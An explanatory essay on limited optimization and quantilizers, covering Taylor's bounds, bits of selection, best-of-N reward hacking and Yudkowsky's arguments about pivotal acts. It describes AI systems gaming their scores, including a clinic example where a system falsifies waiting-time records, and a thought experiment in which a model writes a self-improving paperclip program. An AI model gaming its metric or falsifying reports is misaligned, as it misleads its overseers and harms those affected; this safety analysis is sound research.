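# Whether important tasks can be done with limited optimization

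## Limited optimization and the tasks in question

Limited optimization is a family of proposals for making AI systems safer by restricting how hard they search for the best way to reach a goal. A limited optimizer settles for an action that scores well, usually one that a person might plausibly have taken, rather than looking for the action with the highest score. It will therefore often miss the best action, and some tasks may need something close to the best. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) expects a significant loss of performance, because the restriction applies to all of an agent's planning and execution, and doubts that the safety benefit will be worth this loss. Whether that assessment is right depends on which tasks people want done and how far those tasks go beyond ordinary behavior.

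Limiting optimization is worth considering, even at some loss of performance, because people rarely manage to write down everything they want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects some well-known cases. A system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners raised its score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk fast grew very large legs and fell over, which counted as speed. These systems hadn't malfunctioned; they found ways to score highly that their designers didn't want.

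More capable systems make this worse. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues observe that a game-playing program clever enough to find a glitch will exploit it and ignore the game. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. An action's *hidden cost* is the harm it does that its score leaves out.

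A small error in the score can be harmless if it is small for every policy open to the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if the stated score differs from people's true evaluation by at most ε for every such policy, then the policy with the highest stated score is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one. This is because the score can be at most ε too high for the chosen policy and at most ε too low for the best one. But designers check a score on examples they have seen, and an error that looks small there may be far larger for the policies that a strong search finds.

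Weak searches may give little warning of this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sorts failures under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone selects hard for the measure. Roughly, the forms of failure set in one after another as optimization gets stronger, from noise in the measure to deliberate manipulation by an adversary. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a related result for systems that choose among a model's outputs using an imperfect proxy for quality. As selection gets stronger, true quality may rise throughout, fall from the start, fall and then recover, or rise to a threshold and then decline. In the last case, the best policy is to stop at the threshold.

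### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

The idea behind *mild optimization* is to stop early on purpose. Taylor, Yudkowsky and their co-authors Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch use the term for a system that achieves its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, without searching for the cleverest possible way. Game developers already do something similar when they cap the search depth of computer opponents so that people can enjoy playing them, as do engineers when they stop training a model before it fits its training data too closely. Many AI systems when they wrote were also mild simply because they were weak, and Taylor and colleagues warn that this protection fades as systems improve.

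Giving a system a modest goal does not limit how hard it optimizes. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of a system that has to paint one car pink. A 99.99% chance of having painted the car is better than a 99.9% chance, so a maximizer always has a reason to use more resources to make sure. Asking it to keep its side effects low has a similar flaw, since it may go to strange lengths to push them towards zero.

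Nick Bostrom suggested a *satisficer*, which accepts any action above a threshold. However, a threshold excludes only weak plans. A clever system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability might first consider making as many as physics allows, and that plan meets the threshold. Building a maximizer and giving it the job could also meet the threshold.

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative. It has three parts. The *base distribution* assigns a probability to every action the system might take, and the usual suggestion is to base this on how likely a trusted human would be to take the action. The score ranks the actions. The fraction q, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how selective the system is.

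In Carey's version for a finite list of actions, a q-quantilizer ranks the actions by score and, starting from the top, adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits is kept. The quantilizer then drops all lower-ranked actions, divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they again add up to 1, and draws one action at random according to those probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks at random from the best tenth of the base distribution, measured by probability rather than by number of actions.

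At q = 1, the system discards no actions and imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions to which the base distribution gives some probability. At any value of q, it cannot take an action that the trusted human would never take.

A quantilizer differs from a satisficer in that it draws its action at random. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The person will very likely get a good one without inspecting any. The same reasoning applies to the worry that the agent will build a maximizer. If people in the base distribution hardly ever hand their decisions over to a powerful optimizer, a quantilizer will hardly ever do so either, however well that action scores.

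In an invented example, a clinic asks a system to shorten its recorded waiting time. The base distribution describes what a sensible clinic manager would do, and the score is the predicted cut in recorded waiting time, in minutes.

| Action | Predicted cut (minutes) | q = 1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the clock only when the nurse calls | 40 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
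| Turn away complicated cases | 30 | 2% | 10% | 20% | 0 |
| Text each patient a time slot | 20 | 7% | 35% | 70% | 0 |
| Hire a second triage nurse | 18 | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Open an hour earlier | 12 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stagger staff breaks | 9 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send out forms in advance | 7 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move repeat prescriptions online | 5 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put up clearer signs | 2 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
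| Change nothing | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two actions cause hidden harm, one by falsifying the record and the other by abandoning the sickest patients. Under pure imitation the system takes one of them 3% of the time, and the average predicted cut in waiting time is just under 9 minutes. At q = 0.2 the average rises to 21 minutes and the chance of a harmful action to 15%. Halving q to 0.1 raises the average by three minutes, to 24, and doubles the chance of a harmful action to 30%. At q = 0.01 the system always falsifies the record, reporting a 40-minute improvement when waits have not become any shorter.

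A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This limit bounds the expected hidden harm, and the bound loosens as q shrinks.

### Bits of selection

Comparing tasks requires a unit for *optimization strength*, meaning how far a system's choices are pushed from the base distribution toward a high score. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The amount of optimization in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of unoptimized results that would have been at least as good as the system's result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is one in four and the amount of optimization is 2 bits.

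A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of its base distribution applies log₂(1/q) *bits of selection*, so each additional bit halves the share of the distribution that remains. The top 10% is 3.3 bits, the top 1% is 6.6, and the top one in a million is about 20. In the clinic, texting patients a time slot is a 3.3-bit action, because only a tenth of what the manager might do scores as well or better.

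An amount of optimization is meaningful only relative to a base distribution. Yudkowsky remarks that someone would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Getting a good play takes an enormous amount of selection starting from random letters, but may take only a few bits starting from the output of good playwrights. Much of the disagreement about limited optimization comes down to this choice of starting point, since a better base distribution reduces the selection needed for the same achievement.

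Measuring optimization in bits also leaves out effort. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that his measure doesn't count trials, and two searches that reach equally rare results can differ hugely in the work they take. This omission is tolerable here because the quantilizer's guarantee depends on how rare the chosen actions are in the base distribution, regardless of how much computation it takes to find them.

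### The difficulty in the original proposal

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of quantilizers is the difficulty of finding a base distribution for which a random action from the top 1% will probably solve the task, while a random action from the whole distribution is still safe.

For an easy task, both conditions can hold. The clinic manager's habits are fairly safe, and her better ideas do shorten the queue. But suppose only one action in a million solves the task. Even if the score ranks every solution at the very top, only one in 10,000 draws from the best 1% of the distribution will be a solution, so the system will nearly always choose a reasonable action that doesn't solve the task. The designer can shrink q, but that weakens the guarantee. Or she can choose a more capable base distribution, such as the work of an outstanding research team instead of an average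 one, but then she has to establish that sampling from the new distribution is safe.

Even ordinary human behavior may fail the safety condition. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of Taylor's proposal, lists as a known weakness the case where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. A random human action is then already risky, and imitating humans carries the same risk.

### Four kinds of task

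People who disagree about whether limited optimization can do important tasks often have different tasks in mind. Four kinds come up repeatedly, and there is no reason to expect them to need the same number of bits of optimization.

A *pivotal act* is a single action large enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes Yudkowsky as holding that nothing able to do this is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". Others dispute that anyone should attempt such an act. It is among the most demanding tests of limited optimization. No human has performed one, so a distribution built from human behavior contains few examples, if any.

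A *scientific discovery* is a true and useful finding that nobody had before, such as a treatment for a disease. Taylor and colleagues imagine researchers who ask a system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers would welcome a plan to rent computers and run a broad search through possible remedies, but would reject a plan to spread fast robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. The acceptable plan is an ordinary action, yet it includes a very large search. Screening a million molecules is routine for pharmacologists, even though the drug candidate they find may be one in a million. So it matters a great deal whether one measures optimization by the selection among candidate answers or by the selection among actions in the world. It also matters whether there is a *verifier*, a test of whether a candidate is correct, such as a laboratory assay or a proof checker,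 because a reliable test leaves fewer false successes for the search to find.

An *engineering breakthrough* is a working design that does something earlier designs could not, or does the same job for much less money. Engineers can usually test a design by building a prototype and measuring it. But a design has many parts that must work together, and the tests cover only what someone thought to measure. A battery that stores twice the energy may catch fire in its third year, and a stronger search for capacity could produce this kind of hidden flaw.

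*Alignment research* is work on getting AI systems to do what their operators intend. Some of it yields results that others can check, such as a proof or an experiment on an existing model. Some of it consists of arguments that a method will keep working in systems more capable than any yet built. Taylor and colleagues count a method as unsatisfactory if it works today but would predictably fail in those systems. Nobody can test this before the systems exist, so a score for alignment research rests partly on human judgment, and heavy selection on the score may favor arguments that convince reviewers over arguments that are sound. People already do alignment research for a living, so a base distribution drawn from their work would at least contain the right sort of action, while one for a pivotal act would not. It is unclear how much better than their usual work a result would have to be to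 be useful.

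## How much selection a task needs and how much the safety guarantee allows

Limited optimization is enough for a task if success becomes likely before selection makes the safety guarantee too weak to rely on. For a quantilizer, the selection needed and the selection allowed are both measured in bits, so they can be compared directly. The result depends mainly on how often the base distribution already produces a successful action and how much hidden harm it already carries.

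### Taylor's theorems

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. In MIRI's examples, this limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

The proof starts from the expected hidden cost, which is the sum of each action's hidden cost times its probability. A quantilizer gives no action more than 1/q times its base probability, so each term in the sum, and therefore the total, is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. This requires every hidden cost to be zero or positive, which means that nothing the score leaves out can make an action better. If some actions had hidden benefits, a quantilizer that dropped those actions would lose the benefits, and the total could exceed the bound.

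The proof holds whatever form the hidden harm takes. Designers don't need to list the ways an action could go wrong, as long as they have good reason to think that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same cap gets a higher expected score. If a system can raise each action's probability to at most 1/q times its base value, it does best by giving the highest-scoring actions their maximum probability until the total reaches 1, as a q-quantilizer does.

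The cap has to apply to each action separately because one action might carry all of the hidden cost. If a strategy takes that action 50 times as often as the base distribution does, the expected hidden cost rises 50-fold. In the extreme case, Carey proves, a strategy that gives any probability to an action outside the base distribution has no bound on its losses. He adds that many methods for mixing imitation with optimization have the same problem. They add to the score a bonus for resembling the demonstrations, then choose the action with the highest total. When the possible actions are nearly continuous, each has a base probability close to zero, so choosing any one of them multiplies its probability enormously.

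A limit on the average departure from the base distribution is much weaker than Taylor's cap. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more likely a system has made an action, averaged over the actions it takes. A quantilizer makes every action it keeps more likely by the same factor (apart from any action it splits at the cutoff), so its KL divergence is log₂(1/q) bits. But a system could follow its base distribution 99.9% of the time, and otherwise take one particular action that the base distribution would take once in a trillion. Its KL divergence would be only about 0.03 bits, yet it would have made that action a billion times more likely. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence makes no action more than about 2% more likely.

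*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes the general problem. If very high scores are common enough in the base distribution, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence. For a broad class of such distributions, this can be prevented by limiting Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. Taylor's cap is the strictest limit in the Rényi family.

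### Tasks that either succeed or fail

Some tasks, such as writing a valid proof, have no partial credit. The calculation below applies Taylor's theorem to such a task, but it is not one of her theorems.

Let p be the chance that an action from the base distribution succeeds, and let c be the base distribution's expected hidden cost. Assume that the score ranks every success above every failure. As long as q is at least p, the top fraction q contains all the successes, so the quantilizer succeeds with probability p/q. The bound on its expected hidden cost is c/q. In this range, halving q doubles both the chance of success and the bound, so their ratio stays at p/c. Success becomes certain at q = p, and reducing q further raises the bound without making success more likely.

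For example, suppose the only hidden cost is a catastrophe, and count it as 1. Then c is the chance that an action from the base distribution causes a catastrophe. Let c be one in a billion.

If one action in 1,000 succeeds, a quantilizer can make success nearly certain at q = 1/1,000, and the bound on the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. If one action in 100 million succeeds, the bound for near-certain success is one in ten. The base distribution is equally safe in both cases, so the guarantee is 100,000 times weaker for the harder task only because successes are 100,000 times rarer.

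The *safety margin* is the most selection that can be applied before the bound becomes too weak to rely on. If the bound starts at one in a billion and the designers will accept a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the bound can grow a millionfold, which gives a margin of about 20 bits. The one-in-1,000 task needs 10 bits, so it fits within the margin. The one-in-100-million task needs about 27, and at 20 bits the quantilizer would succeed at it only 1% of the time.

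Trying the harder task 100 times at 20 bits would not get around the limit. It would raise the expected number of successes to one, but it would also raise the bound on total expected hidden cost to one in ten, the same as for a single attempt at full strength. This bound assumes that the harms of separate attempts add up, and the total may be higher if separate steps can combine into something worse.

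The ratio p/c also determines how valuable success must be for the guarantee to justify attempting a task. At full strength, the one-in-100-million task is worth attempting only if the value of success is more than a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. For the one-in-1,000 task, it need only be more than a millionth of that harm. People who agree on p and c can therefore still disagree about how much selection is acceptable if they value a breakthrough differently.

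Since q cannot change the ratio, the designers have to improve the base distribution. Suppose they draw on a better research team, which makes successes 1,000 times more common. If the new team's actions carry ten times the hidden cost, the ratio improves 100-fold, but if they carry 1,000 times as much, it doesn't improve. MIRI mentions that Taylor also considered "targeted-impact" quantilization, which would require low impact only within a specified domain. This might capture more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost, though someone would have to specify the right domain.

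A user can also use up the margin without noticing. Carey observes that a language model of human-like text can be treated as a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt. If a user asks the model to continue a document that people would write one time in a billion, the prompt alone applies 30 bits of selection, before anyone ranks the outputs. He concludes that any safety guarantee obtained this way is very weak.

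So far the calculation has assumed that no failure scores as high as a success. Now suppose that one action in a million is a convincing failure that gets the same top score as a success. In the one-in-100-million task, convincing failures then outnumber successes 100 to one, so the quantilizer succeeds at most about 1% of the time, however small q is. To do better, the designers need a test that distinguishes the two, or a base distribution that produces fewer convincing failures.

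### Tasks where a better result is worth more

Most engineering goals allow partial success. A battery that stores 10% more energy is useful even if it could have stored twice as much. For these tasks, the benefit of selection depends on how scores are spread in the base distribution, and especially on how quickly they become rarer toward the top, in the distribution's *tail*.

Very high scores are extremely rare in a normal distribution (a bell curve) but much more common in a Pareto distribution, as with personal wealth, where a few people have thousands of times the average. The table uses a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, which means that doubling a threshold cuts the share of scores above it to a quarter.

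| Fraction kept (q) | Bits of selection | Average score, normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Average score, Pareto (multiples of the mean) | Growth of the cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1.75 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 2.67 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.37 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 19.9 | 4.95 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 29.9 | 6.16 | 32,000 | 1 billion |

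Narrowing the selection from the top 1% to the top millionth makes the bound on harm 10,000 times larger. If scores are normally distributed, the average score rises from 2.67 to 4.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the designers give up most of their guarantee for less than double the average score. If scores follow a Pareto distribution, the average becomes 100 times higher.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of the square root of 2 ln N for the expected best of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the expected best gets close to this bound for large N. Doubling the expected best therefore requires raising the number of draws to roughly the fourth power, so a designer would have to go from picking the best of 100 to picking the best of about 100 million.

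A limited optimizer loses little by stopping after the first few bits of selection if they provide most of the achievable benefit, but it loses a lot if the best results are thousands of times better than good ones. So two people can agree on the theorem and still disagree about how much mild optimization gives up, because one expects the value of research ideas to vary like people's heights and the other expects it to vary like their wealth.

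Even with Pareto scores, selecting too strongly weakens the guarantee. As q shrinks, the cost bound grows in proportion to 1/q, while the average score of the top fraction q eventually grows more slowly than 1/q for any distribution with a finite average. So if the base distribution has any expected hidden cost, the guaranteed benefit (the average score minus the cost bound) peaks and then falls as the quantilizer drops more of the lowest-scoring actions. The peak comes when the lowest-scoring action it still keeps has a score equal to the guaranteed benefit.

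The position of the peak can depend heavily on how scores are distributed. Suppose the base distribution's expected hidden cost is a millionth of a standard deviation if scores are normal, and a millionth of the mean if they are Pareto. With normal scores, keeping about one action in 200,000 (18 bits of selection) gives the highest guarantee, 4.4 standard deviations. With Pareto scores, keeping one in 250 billion (38 bits) gives the highest guarantee, 250,000 times the mean. This Pareto guarantee is only half the expected score, because the worst possible hidden cost equals the other half.

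Researchers have begun to use such bounds to set the strength of a search. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies robot planners that sample many possible movements and favor those that score well on a reward learned from people's preferences. It derives a setting for how strongly the planner should favor high scores, which the planner can check from its own weights as it runs. It also derives a threshold for when it is better not to search at all.

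All this assumes the scores are accurate, but very high scores are the most likely to be wrong. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) study systems that generate several responses and choose one using an imperfect reward model. As the number of responses grows, the choice depends increasingly on extreme scores, where the reward model may systematically overestimate quality. They find that the best strength of selection depends on how these extreme scores are distributed, known as the tail. Their method estimates the tail for each prompt and adjusts the selection to match. It outperformed methods with a fixed strategy on tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference.

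Their definitions do not carry over directly to the Pareto example, because their scores run from 0 to 1 and they call a tail heavy when many responses lie close to the maximum. In that setting they recommend caution for heavy tails and strong selection for light ones. But the problem of mistaken scores applies to any distribution. A Pareto tail makes strong selection worthwhile only if the true value of the results has that tail. A designer who sees a few plans score 1,000 times the average first has to find out whether they are really that good.

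### The cost of computing a selection

The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw about 1/q actions from the base distribution, score them all and take the best. This requires about 100 draws for the top 1% and a million for the top millionth, and each further bit of selection doubles the number of draws.

The guarantee still holds with this shortcut. The system can only choose an action that appears among its N draws, and the chance that a given action appears is at most N times its base probability. So picking the best of N draws has the same cap on each action's probability as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The designer only needs to be able to sample from the base distribution and score the samples, without calculating any action's probability.

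If one action in 100 million succeeds, 100 million draws have only a 63% chance of including at least one success. She needs 300 million draws for a 95% chance, which triples the cost bound from one in ten to three in ten.

If generating and scoring a plan costs one cent, the one-in-1,000 task costs about $10 and the one-in-100-million task about $1 million. Selection of 40 bits would cost about $11 billion. If scoring a plan means running a laboratory experiment, even 10 bits may be too expensive.

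One way to apply less selection to the same n draws is to pick among them at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* examines this softer rule. In a constructed example with up to 80 draws, it reduced the losses from choosing overrated candidates while keeping a competitive balance between reward and KL divergence. However, it doesn't reduce the number of draws needed to find rare actions.

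When successes are very rare, finding one by sampling is impractical, so a designer would want a system that searches for good plans directly. She would then have to establish that its choices follow a quantilizer's distribution, which would be impractical to check by sampling for the same reason. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. This seems too pessimistic for small amounts of selection, since taking the best of 100 draws is simple, but it is reasonable for the amounts that the hardest tasks might need.

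### When hidden effects can be good

Taylor's bound assumes that the score leaves out only harm. Carey instead divides an action's true value into its score and a hidden part, which may be good or bad. He assumes that the hidden part averages no worse than a known loss across the human demonstrations, then looks for the strategy with the best worst-case performance.

Quantilization still has the best guarantee if hidden harms are unlimited and hidden benefits have a ceiling. But the guarantee gets weaker as the ceiling rises, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose 99% of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden loss of 99. The average is zero, so the demonstrations seem harmless. If the harmful 1% have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose only from that 1%.

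Now suppose hidden harms have a limit and hidden benefits don't. A maximizer then guarantees the highest available score minus the largest possible harm, and an imitator guarantees the average score minus the average hidden loss. Carey shows that the better of these two guarantees is the best available, so a quantilizer in between cannot improve on it. An advertiser choosing the wording of a poster might be in this position. A bad choice can do only limited damage, so if the scores differ enough, she may as well choose the highest-scoring wording.

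If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. The more frequent action could carry an enormous hidden loss and the less frequent one an enormous hidden benefit, which would cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the new strategy.

Carey thought it apt to assume that a fully general, autonomous system could have unlimited effects in both directions, because its actions could have astronomically good or bad consequences. He thought quantilization might suit narrower tasks if it were enough to perform somewhat better than a human demonstrator, and if the demonstrator had put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations. The system would also have to avoid making rare, enormous benefits rarer, and the score would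 have to rise steeply enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile. In 2019 he considered it an open question whether any realistic and potentially pivotal task could be quantilized, and said that settling it would now mainly take experiments.

His conditions are hard to meet for a pivotal act. Such an act may require far more than somewhat better than human performance, and because it changes the whole world, it could easily have large effects in both directions. The conditions look easier to meet for a proof search, where the designer can limit the system to writing text for a proof checker.

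### Why actual harm may be far below the bound

The theorem gives an upper limit on expected hidden harm but doesn't estimate the actual amount. In the one-in-100-million task, a quantilizer that always succeeds has an expected hidden harm equal to the average hidden harm of successful actions. If successful actions are no more dangerous than others, this is one in a billion, the same as for the base distribution. The bound of one in ten is 100 million times higher, and is reached only if every catastrophe in the base distribution comes from an action that also succeeds at the task.

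In the invented clinic, the chance of a harmful action at q = 0.1 was 30%, ten times the manager's 3%. This was the most the bound allows, because the harmful actions had the highest scores. At q = 0.01, the bound would be 300%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

How dangerous successful actions are depends on the task. A correct proof is unlikely to be more harmful than an incorrect one, so strong selection for correctness may add very little risk. A plan to gain control of a market may succeed because of the same features that make it harmful. Applying the bound to the proof search will therefore exaggerate the danger, while assuming that harm is unrelated to success will understate the danger of the market plan.

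Experiments can show how close a system comes to its bound in a particular setting. In Carey's tests on three simulated environments, quantilizers outperformed the maximizer even though he had no guarantee that they would. But the harms that matter most are too rare to show up in a test. A one-in-a-billion catastrophe will almost certainly not occur in a million trials, and its absence cannot show whether selection makes it 1,000 times more likely.

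Designers can get a different bound if they know something about the size of the score's errors. Hsu and colleagues use the mean squared error across the base distribution. For a quantilizer, their bound on the average error grows with the square root of 1/q, so 20 bits of selection raise it 1,000-fold instead of a millionfold. This is an improvement when most scores are wrong by similar amounts, but it doesn't help with rare catastrophes, because squaring the errors gives extreme ones more weight. For a one-in-a-billion catastrophe and 20 bits of selection, the squared-error bound is about 3%, compared with 0.1% from Taylor's theorem.

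Large losses are also mathematically possible under the squared-error assumption. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which choosing the highest-scoring of N responses causes a loss of at least about √N/6 times the typical score error. At N = 10,000, the loss is about 17 times the typical error, even though the score looks accurate on ordinary responses.

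## The case that important tasks need selection far beyond human behavior

Whether a task fits within the safety margin depends on how often ordinary behavior already succeeds at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that for the tasks that would protect the world from dangerous AI, it practically never does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, reaches a similar view by asking how any system could get far beyond what people have already done. Their reasoning translates into an argument against limited optimization with three premises:

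1. The tasks that matter are ones humans have not managed, so successful actions are very rare in human behavior.
2. Picking out something that rare takes strong selection.
3. The safety margin is smaller than the selection needed.

If all three hold, a system mild enough to be safe cannot do these tasks.

For a quantilizer, the second premise follows from Taylor's cap on probabilities. The other two premises need evidence about actual rates. With the 20-bit margin in the earlier example, the argument works only if fewer than about one human action in a million succeeds, and a task can be unprecedented even if its success rate is much higher than that.

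### Safe systems and pivotal acts

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky describes what he has called the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He answers the common question of why developers don't use AI only for some task that seems safe by saying that such a task nearly always either requires powerful thinking that isn't safe or, more commonly, does nothing to stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. A sponge, for example, is very safe, but building one wouldn't stop the other developer.

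He concludes that someone has to use AI for a pivotal act. His standard example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and chose it because it takes slightly more power than he thinks a pivotal act requires. It would involve nanomachines that find and destroy chips in the open world, and a system able to design those would be working in a very dangerous field.

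Yudkowsky thinks no weaker act would be enough, and sees no reason to expect one that would be. The other developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them. If those people could win with their current abilities, they could do it now without AI. Since they can't, they would be relying on an AI system to find something they were not close to finding themselves. One project he considers too weak is having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter.

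He also doubts that a system could learn a pivotal act through practice. Training often works by letting a system fail many times, cheaply and safely. But a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, and nobody would get even 1,000 failed attempts to destroy the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The system would have to learn in a safe, cheap setting and then perform well in a very different one. A quantilizer's designers would also have no record of attempts from which to estimate how often its actions succeed or how much harm they do, and they need both numbers to know whether the task fits within the margin.

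Yudkowsky also thinks people couldn't check the plan for any pivotal act before it is carried out. He argues that a plan they couldn't have made themselves relies on facts they don't know, so they can't work out all its effects.

His standard of safety is loose, however. He would accept a system that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. In the earlier example, raising the acceptable chance of catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in two widens the margin from 20 bits to 29. Even the one-in-100-million task, which needs 27 bits, would then fit. So his conclusion holds only if success is even rarer, the base distribution is much more dangerous than in the example, or designers couldn't get a powerful system to follow the distribution at all.

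Yudkowsky gives most attention to the difficulty of controlling a powerful system. He compares it to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The same skill does both, so a system that can design machines to destroy chips will be close to being able to design machines that kill people. Taylor's theorem concerns a system's behavior rather than its abilities. A true quantilizer would rarely use a dangerous ability if people in its base distribution rarely did the equivalent. But when successes are very rare, designers can't confirm by sampling that they have built a true quantilizer.

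Removing a system's goals might not make strongly optimized answers safe. In the thought experiment *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a user asks a language model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The model has no goals or memory and can't think more than about ten seconds ahead. It suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again to turn each idea into code, and runs the code.

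The user wisely doesn't run the program. If she had, it might have grown into a self-improving system that ruthlessly pursued paperclips, even though the model had no goals. The danger comes from how effective the answer is at producing paperclips, which supports Taylor's decision to limit selection directly instead of relying on a system's lack of goals. The story also suggests that an answer only slightly less obvious than the usual one could be dangerous, but a story can't show how many bits of selection it would take to reach one.

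### Proofs, papers and discoveries

Yudkowsky does not think all intellectual work is equally dangerous. In September 2021, he and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, discussed what AI could safely do. Yudkowsky tailored his answers to Ngo's questions, and in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) he asks people not to call any of those answers his "main argument" unless he has done so himself.

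Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematical proofs. Suppose aliens promised a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. He thought a system might find the proof by memorizing a huge number of fairly shallow patterns and searching widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out. However, he didn't know of any proof that would save the world in reality.

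He gave three reasons why science is harder than mathematics. People have to judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. The system has to form hypotheses about the real world. It also often has to design experiments, which means searching for a setup whose outcome will distinguish between hypotheses. Analyzing data from a particle collider that the system neither built nor ran would fall between mathematics and active science. Again, he knew of no pivotal act that needed only this kind of analysis.

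Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was making progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than engineering nanomachines, because the system would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. His view implies that limited optimization is least likely to be enough for alignment research, the task many safety researchers most want help with, and most likely to be enough for proofs.

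Asking for less doesn't necessarily make a task easier. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 16th century who wants a single mRNA vaccine. Making one would take nearly all the knowledge needed to make a million. If most of the selection goes into producing the first unit, a designer can't bring the task within the safety margin just by asking for fewer units.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI with little general intelligence could do useful science. Yudkowsky replied that if scientific reasoning were that easy, "the publication factories of the modern world" would produce much more real progress. He thought China had spent heavily on universities, doctorates and journals and got little real science, because scientists pass on the essential skills to their students through apprenticeship. In his view, science takes some very shallow steps, many medium ones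 and an occasional very deep one, and it fails if any of them is missing.

Real advances may exist among competent papers but be rare, in which case a system could find them with enough selection and a good test. Or those papers may contain no real advances. Then no amount of selection would help, because a quantilizer can't take an action that has zero probability in its base distribution. The designers would have to build the base distribution from the work of people who do make discoveries.

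Yudkowsky doubts that imitating such people's writing would be enough. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that words expose only part of human thought, so a system trained to imitate them would probably miss much of what makes the thinking work. A powerful enough system might work out what the writers were thinking, but he says it would no longer really be imitating them. This makes a good base distribution harder to build than it sounds, because even a complete collection of a great physicist's papers may contain no examples of how she decided which problem to work on.

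Yudkowsky's claim about scientific institutions has little evidence behind it. He offered no measurements of research quality in China or anywhere else, and described the claim as his personal model of how science works. He also thought it possible that humanity would make little further progress if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Ngo found it a surprising coincidence that humans should be so close to the minimum intelligence needed for progress. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't absolutely rule out a skilled scientist who had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though he thought this very unlikely.

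In 2021 he suspected that adding more layers to systems like GPT-3 would not by itself lead to a GPT-6 that was a true artificial general intelligence. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not produce sound and correct science papers, and largely expected the same of GPT-5. He also remarked that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. By early 2026, Byrnes was saying that language models could work through practically any new Olympiad-style math problem. Research results from 2025 and 2026 test the prediction about GPT-5 more directly.

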